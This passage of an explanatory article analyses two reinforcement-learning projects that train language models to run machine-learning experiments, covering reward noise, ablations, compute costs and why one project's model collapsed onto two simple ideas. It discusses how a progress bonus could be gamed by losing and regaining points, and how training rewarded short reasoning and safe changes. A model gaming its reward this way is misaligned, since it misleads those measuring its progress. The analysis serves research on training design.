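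Lucky scores cause the same trouble as in AIDE's greedy search, because the program after a lucky one will probably receive a penalty even if it is slightly better. The bonus also ignores the size of a change. A model could lose three points in one revision and regain them in three one-point steps, receiving −0.2 and then 0.6 for no net progress. The rule allows this, although Du and colleagues don't report such behaviour.

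A margin would remove most of the false signals. In the same example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.63 points, so the bonus could stay at zero unless the scores differ by at least 1.26 points. The average bonus for a real half-point gain would drop from 0.12 to about 0.02, because most such gains would fall inside the margin. Making the bonus proportional to the change might be a better compromise, since tiny differences would still count, but only a little.

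Noise around the medal thresholds may matter more. If a program's true quality is exactly at the bronze threshold, a slightly lucky score earns a basic reward of 1.0 and a slightly unlucky one earns −0.4. Chance then decides whether the update makes the program more or less likely.

### How much the online stage added

MLExpert's score on MLE-bench Lite rose 34.8 points, from 37.9% to 72.7%. About 70% of that gain came from imitation, before the model learned from its own experiments. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 10.6 points.

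Du and colleagues tested the windowed method by starting from the same supervised model each time and changing the reinforcement learning. Each result is the average of three evaluations on the 22 tasks.

| Training after the supervised stage | Medal rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 1.5 |
| GRPO on whole runs | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| PPO-style training on final rewards | 60.6% | 4.0 |
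| Windows without the progress bonus | 66.7% | 3.0 |
| Windows without the correction for old text | 65.2% | 5.5 |
| Full windowed method | 72.7% | 2.6 |

PPO is an older relative of GRPO, used here with a single reward for the whole run. Neither whole-run method improved on the supervised model. The full windowed method won seven more medals than the supervised model in 66 attempts, a difference of more than three standard errors. If all the methods trained for the same number of hours, GRPO would have had far fewer updates because of the waiting, which may partly explain why it did badly.

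The evidence for the separate parts is weaker. Removing the progress bonus lowered the medal count by four, and removing the correction lowered it by five, both less than two standard errors. The standard errors cover variation across repeated evaluations but not across training runs, which could turn out differently even with the same settings. The bonus may well help even though it has no noise margin, but this experiment can't establish that.

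Some of what the model learned carried over to other work. When the model designed a procedure for solving competition maths problems, reinforcement learning raised the procedure's accuracy from 38.1% to 43.7% on problems from other years. Some of that improvement came from extra computation, because the new procedure called the small fixed model 8.4 times per problem, up from 3.5. MLExpert also beat the published result by more than 10% on five of ten scientific tasks, while the original model did so on none. That test measured the combined effect of both training stages and used one run per task.

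In one competition, on identifying birds from recordings, the online stage seems to have helped the model keep improving its program for longer. The supervised model and the final model started with similar programs, scoring 0.60 and 0.58. The supervised model reached 0.88, while the final model reached 0.964 after moving from hand-made sound features to a pretrained audio network and then adjusting its training. Du and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the online stage has this effect.

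### When the average rises and the best does not

Si and colleagues saw a less encouraging pattern when they trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to propose research ideas for the two tasks from their evolutionary search. The model described each idea in words, and separate software wrote and ran the code. The reward was the score from that search (accuracy or the reciprocal of the loss), or 0 if the idea failed to run.

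| | Maths task | Pre-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per update | 256 | 128 |
| GPUs per idea | 1 | 8 |
| GPUs needed at once | 256 | 1,024 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 (after 40 rounds) | 0.246 (after 68 rounds) |
| Reward of the starting code | 0.480 | 0.307 |

The average reward rose on both tasks but stayed below that of the unmodified starting code. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend.

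Fewer crashes could explain the whole rise in average reward on the pre-training task. If every idea that ran successfully had matched the starting code's reward of 0.307, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran successfully, and 0.246 would mean 80%. The paper reports the rise as a fall in validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are reciprocals of the average rewards, which count failed ideas as zero, so they don't measure how well the successful programs trained.

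Si and colleagues read the ideas and found that the model had converged on two simple ones. One swaps a standard normalisation step for another, and the other averages the network's parameters over recent training steps. These two ideas made up 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. The model's reasoning before each idea also got much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short reasoning and easy changes.

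This behaviour earns the model a higher average reward. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.310, while an ambitious one fails nine times out of ten, scoring 0, and otherwise scores 0.320. The average rewards are 0.310 and 0.032, so training strongly favours the safe idea. Yet a batch of 128 ambitious ideas would almost certainly contain at least one that scores 0.320. Evolutionary search can keep that program and build on it, whereas reinforcement learning on the average reward teaches the model to avoid ambitious ideas.

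Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model ideas from earlier rounds, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. None gave a clear gain in the first few rounds, and the team stopped the experiments early. The main runs needed dozens of rounds to raise even the average, so these short experiments are weak evidence against the remedies.

Repeating such experiments is expensive. At 25 minutes per idea, one round of the pre-training task takes up to 427 GPU-hours, and 68 rounds take about 29,000. One training run on one task would therefore cost about $93,000 at the earlier rate of $3.20 per GPU-hour. A team with eight GPUs would have to test the ideas one at a time and wait more than two days for each update.

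### Why MLExpert gained

Both projects trained models of similar size with rewards from real experiments, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | MLExpert | Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Many competitions | One prompt for each of two research tasks |
| What the model writes | Code and decisions throughout a long run | One idea, which other software turns into code |
| Reward | Medal levels plus a progress bonus, with negative rewards for failure | The score itself, or 0 for failure |
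| Starting model | Qwen3.6-35B after supervised training on machine learning runs | Qwen3-30B without that training |
| Measure of success | Medal rate on other competitions | Average and best reward on the same task |

Training on many competitions probably protects against the collapse onto two ideas. No single trick wins medals on photographs, bird recordings and tables of figures, so a model that always proposed the same change would lose reward on most tasks. With only one prompt, nothing stops the model from giving the same answer every time. MLExpert also had a better start because, after supervised training, it could already win medals on most of the Lite tasks, which gave it good attempts to reinforce.

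The choice of measure may explain the difference in results as much as the training does. A medal rate is an average over runs, so a model can raise it by making fewer mistakes with methods it already uses. The best reward, which Si and colleagues report, rises only if the model finds a better solution than before. They note that reinforcement learning in maths and coding often produces the same pattern, in which the model succeeds more often on a single attempt but no more often when it has many.

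MLExpert's results can't show whether the same is true of its online stage. Du and colleagues could test this by running the supervised model and the final model at least 20 times on each task and comparing their best results. If the supervised model eventually won medals on the same tasks, reinforcement learning would have made it more reliable without extending what it can do. That would still save a lot of computing when each attempt takes 12 hours, but it would give the next round of search few programs that the supervised model couldn't have found with more attempts.
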